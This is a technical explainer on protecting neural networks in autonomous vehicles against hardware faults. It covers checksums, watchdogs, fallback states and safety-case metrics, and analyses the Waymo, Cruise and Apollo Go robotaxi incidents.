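Faults in some bits and layers do far more harm than others, so engineers can save resources by protecting those bits and layers first. In Ma and Bloom's networks, the top bit of the weights caused 56 per cent of the damage from single flips and the next bit 32 per cent. Protecting only the top bit with an error-correcting code increased storage by about 2 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for all eight bits. At lower fault levels, top-bit protection scored 0.64 and full protection 0.49, where lower is better. It therefore kept about 70 per cent of the benefit for an eighth of the extra storage. For the example network, it would save about 2.7 megabytes compared with full protection, which is worthwhile on a very small chip. Elsewhere, full protection adds little enough storage to be the better choice.

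Selective protection is more useful for computation than for memory. Huang and colleagues propose checksums on only the most sensitive layers of a language model, because later layers can partly correct errors in the less sensitive ones. They point out that checksums require extra memory accesses, and that language models already spend much of their time waiting for memory. But they estimate the overhead by counting arithmetic operations, which leaves out those accesses.

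*RAPID-DNN* injects faults into each layer of a network to measure the layer's sensitivity, then searches for a way to divide the network between two kinds of accelerator that balances speed, energy and the expected loss of accuracy. Across five image networks with simulated faults, this improved accuracy by an average of 9.81 percentage points, but increased delay by 2.38 per cent and energy use by 3.34 per cent. Most of the gain should disappear if all the available chips are equally reliable.

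After retraining a network, engineers have to measure the sensitivity of its parts again or risk protecting the wrong layers.

### Whether software can replace duplicated hardware

The methods cover different faults, so overhead alone isn't enough to choose between them. The table shows how they apply to the delivery vehicle, assuming the software adds up the weights for the checksums when it loads the weights.

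| Fault | Error-correcting memory | Integer checksums | Repeating on the same circuit | Second processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit in a weight | Corrects it | Usually detect it | Misses it | Detects it only with its own copy of the weights |
| One wrong sum | Misses it | Detect it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Permanently defective multiplier | Misses it | Usually detect it | Often misses it | Detects it |
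| Error in an activation function | Misses it | Miss it | Detects it if transient | Detects it |
| Halted processor | Misses it | Miss it | Misses it | Detects it |
| Dip in a shared power supply | Misses it | May miss it | May miss it | May miss it |

Checksums can protect stored weights and matrix products at a much lower cost than a second accelerator. If the 12 per cent overhead from the Ascend chip also applied to the vehicle's processor, the time per image would rise from 25 to 28 milliseconds, and the processor would still finish before the next image arrived. An embedded chip may have less spare memory bandwidth, so engineers have to measure the overhead on the actual device.

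Software alone cannot reliably check the processor it runs on, because the check stops if the processor halts, and a defective processor may calculate the checksum wrongly or skip the comparison. Separate hardware therefore has to confirm that the checks have run and that results arrive on time. This can be a small lockstep processor with its own power supply and clock, which costs far less than a second accelerator because it doesn't have to run the network.

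## Switching to a safe state when a fault is found

Detecting a fault helps only if the vehicle then does something safer than carrying on. It should reach a *safe state*, meaning one that poses no unreasonable risk, such as being parked off the road. The *fallback* is the reduced mode or manoeuvre that replaces normal operation. Choosing the right state and reaching it in time can be harder than detecting the fault, though the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC TR 24028 covers the transfer to a safe state in half a sentence of clause 9.8.

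### Systems that can stop and systems that must keep working

Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if it can respond to a fault by shutting down, as a delivery vehicle can by braking to a halt. They call it *fail-operational* if it has to keep working until, for example, it has landed or someone takes over. A drone at 60 metres falls if it cuts the power, and a ventilator that switches itself off may kill the patient. The same vehicle may need both properties, because it can stop where it is in a car park, but in the middle lane of a motorway it may have to keep steering for half a minute to reach the hard shoulder.

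A system usually has several reduced modes between full operation and standstill. Cruise (2024), then General Motors' robotaxi company, submitted to California regulators an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent that describes five such modes, or "degraded states".

| State | What is wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | A harmless fault that needs servicing | Finishes its shift |
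| DS2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Completes its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| DS3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside |
| DS4 | Part of the main driving system has failed | Slows gradually on the backup system and steers clear of places such as intersections |
| DS5 | The whole main driving system has failed | Stops quickly in its lane |

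Cruise ranked the states by how well the car could still drive, so a failed sensor and a failed computer could lead to the same response. The worse the fault, the fewer places the car could stop. A car in state DS5 might stop in the middle of an intersection.

### The reaction-time rule

A fallback has to take effect before the fault can cause harm:

detection time + decision time + reaction time ≤ time from the fault to possible harm

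The car safety standard ISO 26262 calls the right-hand side the fault-tolerant time interval.

Suppose the delivery vehicle is moving at 15 m/s. It needs 100 milliseconds to detect a fault, 50 to decide what to do and 150 for the brakes to take effect. In those 0.3 seconds it travels 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 metres. If the brakes then slow it by 5 m/s every second, it needs another 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop, or 27 metres in total.

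If a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead when the fault occurs, the brakes must take effect within 7.5 metres, or half a second, for the vehicle to stop in time. They take effect after 0.3 seconds, so the vehicle stops three metres short of her. If she is 25 metres ahead, they would have to take effect within 0.17 seconds, so the vehicle hits her at about 4.5 m/s (16 km/h).

Detection time is measured from the start of the fault, not from the first visible symptom. If a checksum of the stored weights runs once a second, it may take a full second to find a flipped bit. If decision and reaction take another 0.2 seconds, the vehicle would travel up to 18 metres before braking took effect. Checksums on the matrix products computed for each image would find most such flips much sooner.

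Steering faults also limit how long the switch to a backup can take. Suppose a wrong command accelerates the vehicle sideways at 3 m/s² for t seconds, and the backup then accelerates it equally hard the other way. The vehicle moves 1.5t² metres sideways during the fault and another 1.5t² metres before it stops moving sideways. If it starts half a metre from the edge of its lane, the backup must take over within 0.41 seconds to keep it in the lane.

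Driving more slowly helps with nearly every fault. At 5 m/s, the same vehicle stops within 4 metres instead of 27, so a low-speed mode is often useful even when the first fault does not require a stop.

### Watchdog timers

A crashed computer cannot report its own crash, so a small timer circuit called a watchdog detects it. The watchdog counts down from, say, 100 milliseconds. The main program restarts the count whenever it finishes a cycle of work, which happens every 33 milliseconds in the delivery vehicle. If the program hangs, the count reaches zero and the watchdog triggers the fallback. The watchdog needs its own clock because a fault in a shared clock would stop both the program and the timer.

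Many watchdogs only restart the computer. If the restart takes 20 seconds, a vehicle moving at a constant 15 m/s travels 300 metres without control. A vehicle's watchdog therefore also has to apply the brakes, through a circuit that bypasses the main computer.

If a background routine restarts the watchdog's count, it may keep doing so while the camera software is stuck. A better design restarts the count only after every essential task has finished in the right order. Some watchdogs also treat restarting the count too early as a fault, since a program caught in a short loop might do so thousands of times a second.

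A watchdog timer detects missing or mistimed signals, but not wrong results. A defective processor that returns a wrong score every 33 milliseconds still resets the timer on schedule, so the watchdog does not detect the fault.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Nobody can prove that a neural network with 25 million weights will always brake in time, but engineers can come much closer to proving it for a short program that only brakes. The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, combines a complex controller with a simple one. The complex controller normally drives, and a switch hands control to the simple one before the vehicle reaches a state from which the simple one could not recover. Aviation engineers usually call this approach runtime assurance.

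With the figures above, the simple controller needs 0.3v + v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v m/s. The switch therefore has to act when an obstacle comes within 27 metres at 15 m/s, or within 4 metres at 5 m/s. If the network brakes early enough, the switch never acts. The distance must also allow for what a faulty network might do during the 0.3 seconds. If the network accelerates the vehicle at 3 m/s² in that time, stopping from 15 m/s takes about 30 metres rather than 27.

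The switch does not have to identify the fault, because a flipped weight, an overheated chip and an ordinary mistake by an undamaged network all lead to the same action. The measured distance must come from a source other than the network, such as a radar that reliably detects the obstacles that matter. A larger allowance makes the vehicle safer in theory, but it may also make the vehicle brake for every parked car it passes.

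### Checkers and second channels

A checker compares each command with a limit and can block any command outside it. Clause 9.9 of ISO/IEC TR 24028 describes safety functions that monitor whether an AI's decisions stay "in a tolerable range" and bring the system into a defined state if they don't.

After the checker blocks a command, the vehicle still needs another one to carry out. If radar shows an object 20 metres ahead and the checker blocks a command to hold speed, the vehicle should brake. But if the checker blocks a sharp swerve, driving straight on may hit whatever the network was steering around. Letting every braking command through is also risky, because an unnecessary emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision. Capping a command is sometimes better than blocking it, as the revised 737 MAX software does with stabiliser movements.

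When stopping at once is too dangerous, a second channel has to keep the vehicle moving or the aircraft flying. It can be less capable than the first. To reach a lay-by 300 metres away at 10 m/s, a vehicle's backup needs 30 seconds of power, steering, braking and enough sensing to stay in its lane. A drone's backup might only hold the aircraft level and bring it down slowly. The second channel should already be running when the first one fails. If it takes two seconds to start, a vehicle moving at 15 m/s travels 30 metres before the backup takes over.

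### How fallbacks fail

A fallback may depend on the part that has failed. If the main computer, the watchdog and the electric brakes share a battery, one loose terminal disables all three, a simple example of a common-cause failure. Heavy lorries avoid this problem with spring brakes. Air pressure holds these brakes off, so the springs apply them if pressure is lost.

It is harder to notice that a safety checker and the network it checks share information than that they share a power supply. If the checker relies on the network's own list of objects, it will allow the car to drive into a pedestrian the network has missed.

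A system can also switch back and forth between normal and safe modes. Suppose a processor reaches 95 °C and the vehicle changes to a slow mode with less computing. The processor cools to 94 °C, normal mode resumes, and the chip overheats again within seconds. A gap between the two thresholds prevents this. For example, normal mode might resume only after the processor has stayed below 80 °C for a minute. For serious faults, the reduced mode should stay on until someone has inspected the vehicle. The original MCAS kept restarting, whereas Cruise defined its degraded states by "latched" failures, which in engineering usage remain set after the symptom has gone.

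A backup that runs only in emergencies can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose one fails once every 10,000 hours on average. If the software tests it before each eight-hour shift, the chance that it has already failed when the vehicle needs it is about 0.04 per cent. If nobody tests it for 2,000 hours, the average chance over that period is about 9 per cent.

A fallback that asks a person for help needs a working network and a free operator. In a hypothetical fleet, 40 operators who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 80 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, 20 requests come in each minute. If a citywide event raises this to 200, the backlog grows by 120 a minute. A car that asks for help ten minutes into the event joins a queue of 1,200 and waits 15 minutes. A real fleet had the same problem in December 2025.

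### Waymo in the San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a power failure switched off traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers were without power at one point, and that videos showed Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

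Waymo did not report any fault in the cars. According to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests, and the backlog led to delays that added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and it says they had worked in smaller outages.

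The account is plausible, but it comes from the operator. It omits how many cars stalled and how long they waited, so a success rate can't be calculated from the 7,000 crossings.

Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car as independent.

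Waymo eventually paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began sending the fleet information about regional outages so that cars could cross intersections with dead traffic lights more decisively. This should reduce requests for human confirmation, but the cars will also make more decisions that no person has checked.

A later recall shows that continuing to drive can be the wrong response. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that Waymo recalled the software of 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 because, on faster roads, it could recognise standing water and slow down, yet still drive into it. An empty Waymo had entered a flooded lane in San Antonio on 20 April. Waymo restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent fix.

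### The Cruise pull-over manoeuvre

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi's fallback then injured her further. Exponent reconstructed what happened after the second collision. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which combined the published timelines, is the source for when remote staff connected.

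| Time from the robotaxi's first contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 3.8 s | The car's traction control responds to wheel slip |
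| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a degraded state |
| 8.8 s | The robotaxi stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 12 km/h. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed. The right front camera had needed recalibration that morning, but technicians had completed the work, and the car was not in a degraded state before the crash.

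The car chose the wrong fallback. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, it should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. The collision software used tracking data from just before the impact to work out where the car had been hit. The lidar sensors had detected little of the pedestrian at that point except one raised leg, so the collision software in effect had the same incomplete view of her as the driving software. It wrongly concluded that she had hit the side of the car, and therefore chose to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place.

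Cruise's software already treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian when choosing its response. A much cruder rule, staying stopped after hitting any such object, would have worked better because the mistake about the side impact would not have mattered.

The car stopped dragging the pedestrian because of a check on its own hardware. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software treated this as a malfunction. The check did not detect the pedestrian, but without it the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet (30 metres), according to Koopman.

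Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote staff, who connected within five seconds, instead of moving off a twentieth of a second after stopping. He suggests that harsh criticism of earlier incidents in which Cruise's cars had blocked traffic may have influenced the company's design choices. He also objects to the industry's term for the goal of such a manoeuvre, a "minimal risk condition". The standard that defines it, SAE J3016, requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal.

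Cruise recalled the collision software on 950 driving systems, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. It said the car in the original collision would have stayed where it was if it had been running the corrected software.

### The Apollo Go stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads across Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and attributed the disruption to a suspected system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were involved, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a Reuters report. Police reported no injuries.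 Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media said some had been stuck for nearly two hours.

The event was large but did not necessarily affect the whole fleet. Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that Apollo Go has more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, so 100 cars would be less than a tenth of them.

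Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, but the cause is less certain. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), from the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng, attributes the event to a fault in the cloud system. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the same site, adds that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered a minimal-risk strategy of stopping where they were. Neither cites an official finding. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) instead says that the cars activated no emergency protocol, although it also describes blinking hazard lights. From outside, a car following a protocol to stop in its lane looks much like one that has frozen.

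If the column is right, the cars responded far too drastically. A car that loses its connection still has working cameras, computer, steering and brakes. On Cruise's scale, it could at least pull over, as in DS3, but these cars stopped in their lanes as if the whole driving system had failed.

One passenger said the car's emergency button repeatedly cut him off and he had to call customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan the next day, and by 3 August it had resumed in three districts.

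### Whether stopping is safe

The operators' case for stopping is strongest when the computer may be faulty. A stationary car can't run into anyone, and braking to a stop needs fewer working parts than any other manoeuvre. Operators also say that stopping and pulling over protect traffic. Waymo says it parked its cars to avoid adding to the congestion or obstructing emergency vehicles, and Cruise described its post-collision manoeuvre as a way to reduce safety risks and disruption.

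Stopping also moves some of the risk to other people. Exponent assumes that a driver takes 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. At 80 km/h, that driver covers 44 to 67 metres before starting to brake for a car stopped in the lane. According to the ifeng column, several rear-end collisions followed the stop in Wuhan.

Cities object mainly to blocked streets and delayed emergency crews. Koopman notes that both had caused tension between San Francisco and Cruise before the October crash. After the Wuhan stop, Chinese authorities suspended new robotaxi licences and prevented companies from adding driverless cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). The ifeng column describes a draft national standard, completed in June 2026, that would require a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communication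 is unreliable or remote help fails.

That requirement addresses the weakest part of the operators' case. When a single car's computer fails, stopping on a quiet street is a small nuisance and probably the best available outcome. But if an outside event makes a hundred cars stop together, they can block the roads that ambulances need, even if each car's decision was reasonable on its own. Waymo's and Apollo Go's cars appear to have still been able to drive when they stopped, so pulling over locally would have been the better fallback for them. The exception, as the Cruise crash showed, is a car that may have hit a person, which should not move until someone has looked.

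The San Francisco outage was also a fairly mild test. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman's view that, after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand some proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could cut the power, the mobile network and the link to remote staff at once, and block some of the places where a car normally pulls over.

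## Judging whether the protection is enough

Someone other than the designers should decide whether the checks, the protected memory and the fallback leave an acceptable risk. In the risk process that Steimers and Schneider propose, developers define the tolerable risk before they assess any hazard, which makes it harder to adjust the limit afterwards to fit the results. The limit comes largely from an unspoken social consensus, which depends on factors such as possible damage, benefit, cost and whether people take the risk voluntarily. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a delivery vehicle has not agreed to the risk, which is a reason to set a strict limit.

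### The evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides one main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. For the delivery vehicle, the main claim might be that hardware faults endanger a pedestrian at most ten times in a billion hours. An assessor should ask for at least five kinds of evidence and look for the assumption behind each.

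| Evidence | What it should show | Assumption to question |
|---|---|---|
| Fault list | How each part can fail, and what follows | The engineers missed no combination, such as the repeated spikes on the Qantas flight |
| Failure rates | How often each fault occurs | The rates apply to this exact part, voltage, temperature and altitude |
| Fault injection | What share of faults does harm | The injected faults resemble real ones, and the network is the version on sale |
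| Coverage | What share of harmful faults the checks catch | The checks themselves still work |
| Fallback tests | The vehicle reaches a safe state in time | The tests included the worst speeds, places and moments |

An FMEDA often combines the first four. The last step of a chip's FMEDA is to calculate the standard's safety metrics, according to New Electronics' *Hardware progress*.

The final figure is a product of these results, so an error in any one of them changes it by the same factor. If the raw failure rate is ten times too low, the final figure is also ten times too low, however many injection trials the engineers ran.

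According to *SISSA* (2024), a study of faults and attacks in vehicle networks, ISO 26262 calculations also assume that each component fails at a constant rate throughout its life, which is wrong for worn flash memory and defective processors. A draft ISO report (2023) on predictive maintenance says that safety standards have traditionally treated degrading parts with "simplified assumptions of static behaviours".

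### A small safety case for image networks

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked through part of such an argument for image classifiers protected by limits on activation values. Their diagram links goals to evidence and records the context in which the evidence holds. For each type of fault, they calculate:

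loss rate = failure rate × [(1 − share detected) + (1 − share mitigated)]

They then multiply each loss rate by the severity of that loss and add up the products. If the system detects 99 per cent of failures and mitigates 99 per cent, about 2 per cent lead to a loss. The formula is an approximation for well-protected systems, since with no detection or mitigation it would give two losses for every failure.

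The researchers measured detection in 500 trials, each with a flipped bit in the weights and 1,000 images. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, a flip turned a correct answer into a wrong one for 1.8 per cent of images. More than 99 per cent of those wrong answers came with an activation value outside its normal range, so a range check would have flagged them.

An assessor can use that result only for systems similar to those tested. The networks stored their weights as 32-bit floats, and the trials flipped only sign and exponent bits, one at a time. The safety case also assumes that whenever a calculation produces an infinity or a NaN, the system can switch to a fallback or repeat the work in time. The delivery vehicle's weights are 8-bit integers, for which Ma and Bloom found range limits almost useless. If the vehicle's maker cited Geissler and colleagues' 99 per cent as the coverage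 of a range check, the assessor should reject the figure, although it is sound for the networks they tested.

### Integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) reproduces the failure-rate limits for each level, shown here converted from hourly rates to FIT.

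| Level | Dangerous failures per billion hours (FIT) | Chance of dangerous failure each time the function has to act |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 to 10 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10 to 100 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 1 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |

The hourly limits apply to functions in constant or frequent use, such as steering, and the others to functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown. Fowler stresses that a level applies to a safety function, not a component, so a processor advertised as "SIL 3" does not make the vehicle's braking SIL 3.

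ISO 26262, the car standard, uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers choose the level from the severity of the possible harm, how often the vehicle is in situations where it could occur, and how well people could avert it. A driverless vehicle has no driver to avert it. A Texas Instruments guide to failure rates (2020) lists three targets for the hardware.

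| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | Dangerous random hardware failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | At least 90% | At least 60% | At most 100 FIT |
| ASIL C | At least 97% | At least 80% | At most 100 FIT |
| ASIL D | At least 99% | At least 90% | At most 10 FIT |

The ASIL D limit of 10 FIT lies on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4, but the two standards have different requirements, so their levels are not interchangeable.

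### What the hardware metrics measure

The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's failure rate that cannot cause harm by itself, either because the faults are harmless or because a check catches them:

metric = 1 − rate of uncovered dangerous faults ÷ total rate of faults in safety-related hardware

For example, Texas Instruments (2021) gives failure rates for a chip that connects computers to a vehicle's data network. The chip's safety-related parts have a total failure rate of 19.08 FIT, of which 3.67 FIT remain dangerous. The metric is therefore 1 − 3.67/19.08, or about 81 per cent.

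A system can meet its percentage target and still have a high rate of dangerous faults. The delivery vehicle's unprotected weight memory has 100,000 FIT of bit flips, of which about 1,000 FIT are harmful. Its metric is 1 − 1,000/100,000 = 99 per cent, which just meets the ASIL D target, but the dangerous rate is 100 times the limit of 10 FIT. The percentage is high only because the harmless flips enlarge the total, so an assessor should always ask for the absolute rate too.

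The latent fault metric covers hidden faults that do harm only in combination with another fault. A broken safety mechanism is the usual example. *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*, a conference presentation, separates the part of a mechanism that acts from the part that only monitors. A circuit that corrects memory errors can cause harm at once if it starts changing correct bits, while a failed error-detection circuit does no harm until a bit flips.

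The absolute limit in the last column of the table is the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF). Some safety cases will not contain this number, because ISO 26262-5:2018 offers two alternative methods, according to Infineon, and PMHF is only one of them. The other, listed in iTeh's summary of the standard, is to evaluate each possible cause of a dangerous failure separately.

None of these figures includes design mistakes. Texas Instruments notes in its 2020 guide that both standards exclude systematic failures from the calculation. The software update that made Amazon's drones fall by giving them a false altitude would not have raised their FIT rate. The standards address such mistakes by requiring a rigorous development process, so an assessor also needs the review records, test reports and a list of changes since the last release.

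### The remaining rate in the delivery vehicle

The fault-injection test on the example network left 1,000 FIT of harmful flips in the weight memory. The rate that remains after the checks is:

remaining rate = harmful rate × (1 − coverage)

Coverage of 99 per cent leaves 10 FIT, and 99.5 per cent leaves 5 FIT. In a fleet of 10,000 vehicles running around the clock, 10 FIT amounts to a little under one dangerous event a year, and 5 FIT to one about every 27 months.

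A result of 10 FIT equals the ASIL D limit, which leaves no room for error. Sampling error alone means the harmful rate could be between 800 and 1,200 FIT, so 99 per cent coverage would leave 8 to 12 FIT. If the memory's true bit-flip rate is ten times the assumed rate, even 99.5 per cent coverage leaves 50 FIT.

The engineers need separate evidence for the coverage figure. Even if the checks had caught all 96 harmful flips in the injection test, the engineers could be 95 per cent confident only that coverage is above about 97 per cent, which would leave up to 31 FIT. To show 99.5 per cent coverage with the same confidence, they would need the checks to catch about 600 harmful flips and miss none. Only one flip in 100 is harmful, so this would take about 60,000 random trials.

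For error-correcting memory, most of those trials are unnecessary, because the code is mathematically guaranteed to correct any single flipped bit in a word. The assessor can concentrate on the remaining cases, such as a particle that flips several bits at once or a fault in the correction circuit.

The calculation also assumes that the checks are working and that the fallback succeeds every time. Suppose 1 per cent of the vehicles are driving with a check that has failed unnoticed. Those vehicles have no protection, and the average rate rises from 5 FIT to

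1,000 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 15 FIT

The result is the same if every check works but the fallback fails in 1 per cent of the cases where it is needed. Testing the checks at start-up may therefore reduce the risk more than raising coverage by another half a percentage point.

### Why one memory cannot use the whole allowance

The limit of 10 FIT applies to the combined failure rate of all the hardware that could defeat one safety goal, such as braking for pedestrians, if it failed. For the vehicle, that includes the camera, processor, data link, power supply and brakes as well as the memory. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)* describes the same principle for industrial machines under IEC 61508, where engineers add up the dangerous-failure rates of the components in the chain and the sum has to stay within the limit.

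Three components can exceed the 10 FIT allowance. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the example of a ready-made control computer that takes up 3 FIT. Adding 3.67 FIT for the network chip and 5 FIT for the weight memory brings the total to 11.67 FIT. The computer and the network chip alone leave 3.33 FIT for everything else. If the memory may use 1 FIT of that, its checks need 99.9 per cent coverage.

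Adding the rates is simple when each fault does harm by itself. With backups, the result can depend on which part fails first. If the circuit that switches to the backup computer fails first, the vehicle loses control when the main computer fails, but if the circuit fails after a successful switch, its failure has no effect. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) compares several ways of distributing a car's guidance functions over its hardware, using a type of fault tree that can represent the order of failures. According to the paper, most analyses under ISO 26262 consider only single failures and pairs, whereas its method also covers larger combinations.

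Such analysis is harder on more powerful hardware. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* warns that automated vehicles need far more powerful computers than traditional car controls do, and that this makes many of the standard's detailed techniques very burdensome or even impossible to apply. An assessor should therefore ask which parts of the processor the engineers analysed and which they covered with a general estimate.

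### Why driving cannot prove 10 FIT

A developer might offer a long record of safe driving instead of all this analysis. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below λ, the developer needs enough hours to bring this probability down to 5 per cent:

T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

A rate of 10 FIT is 0.00000001 failures an hour, so T is about 300 million hours. Running around the clock with no dangerous hardware failures, one vehicle would need about 34,000 years to reach that total, and a fleet of 10,000 would need nearly three and a half years. If one such failure occurred, the requirement would rise to about 474 million hours.

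The record would also have to come from the same design. A new version of the network may be more sensitive to flipped bits, so hours driven with the old version count for less. The developer would also have to recognise every hardware failure. If it mistakes nine out of ten for ordinary network errors, the true rate could be ten times the recorded rate.

A safety case avoids the problem by measuring quantities that are less rare. At 100,000 FIT, a thousand boards in a laboratory should show about 100 bit flips in six weeks. Measuring the harmful share took 9,604 trials in software, and measuring the coverage would take about 60,000. Each measurement is feasible, but the product of the results is only as reliable as the assumptions that connect them. Road tests are still useful for checking those assumptions. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and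 AI Systems* (2024), an identical edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, notes that physical tests can reveal effects that are hard to simulate, such as hardware delays in a control loop and faults that spread between parts.

### Amazon's fault tests

In Amazon's two fault tests, the MK30 has to fly home after software stops one of its motors or disables its primary flight computer. Amazon says its engineers repeat both tests at different points in a mission, including just after launch, at the moment of delivery, and in vertical and horizontal flight. They also looked for single points of failure, such as a power source that supplies both a component and its backup.

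These tests are good evidence that the fallback works under real aerodynamic forces and delays. Varying the timing matters because a drone that has just taken off has little height in which to recover.

Tests in which engineers trigger a fault prove much less about faults in general than about the fault they trigger. A motor stopped on command doesn't disturb other parts, whereas a broken propeller blade may shake the airframe, and a short circuit may lower the voltage for the other motors. The tests also leave out parts that keep sending wrong but plausible values. They don't show how often motors or computers fail, because the engineers choose when the fault occurs.

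Amazon does not say how many times it ran each test or how often the drone recovered. If a fallback fails 1 per cent of the time, a series of 50 tests has about a 60 per cent chance of showing no failures. It takes about 300 successes in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the fallback works at least 99 per cent of the time.

Amazon's total flight time is too short to show that dangerous failures are as rare as 10 FIT, or 10 per billion hours. The company reported 5,166 flights totaling 1,300 hours. Even without a failure, that would show only that dangerous failures happen less than once in about 430 hours. Showing 10 FIT would take 300 million hours, about 230,000 times as many. Two MK30s had also crashed at the test range in December 2024.

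### What standards and the law require

The hardware targets for cars still come from the 2018 edition of ISO 26262-5. Standards Norway's *ISO/DIS 26262-5* lists a third edition as a draft. That edition would exempt systems already under development when it is published, so the 2018 targets will remain relevant for years.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the car standards to AI. It covers random hardware errors in AI components, systematic errors and inadequate outputs. Developers who follow it are expected to build a safety argument from the evidence. It is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard.

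ISO/IEC TR 5469 applies to AI in any industry. Clause 8.6 of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition agrees with Steimers and Schneider that hardware needs to be as reliable for AI as for other systems. Clause 9.4.4 suggests injecting faults, for example into individual weights. Clause 9.4.3 says that the target failure rate and the desired confidence should determine the size of a test, but it doesn't set a failure rate. The certification company Nemko says on its page *ISO/IEC TR 5469* that the report contains no mandatory requirements.

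ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to ISO/IEC TR 5469, has one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. Work on the requirements began in May 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 22440-1*. The comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's page *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*. Several stages normally follow a committee draft, so assessors in late 2026 probably still have to rely on TR 5469, which BSI's *ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024* (2024) lists as current.

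Aviation has the strictest general rule. For large aircraft, a catastrophic failure must occur less than once per billion flight hours (1 FIT), and no single fault may cause it. The rule applies whether or not the system contains a neural network. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance, adds that applicants should assess how the hardware and software on the aircraft differ from those used in training. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

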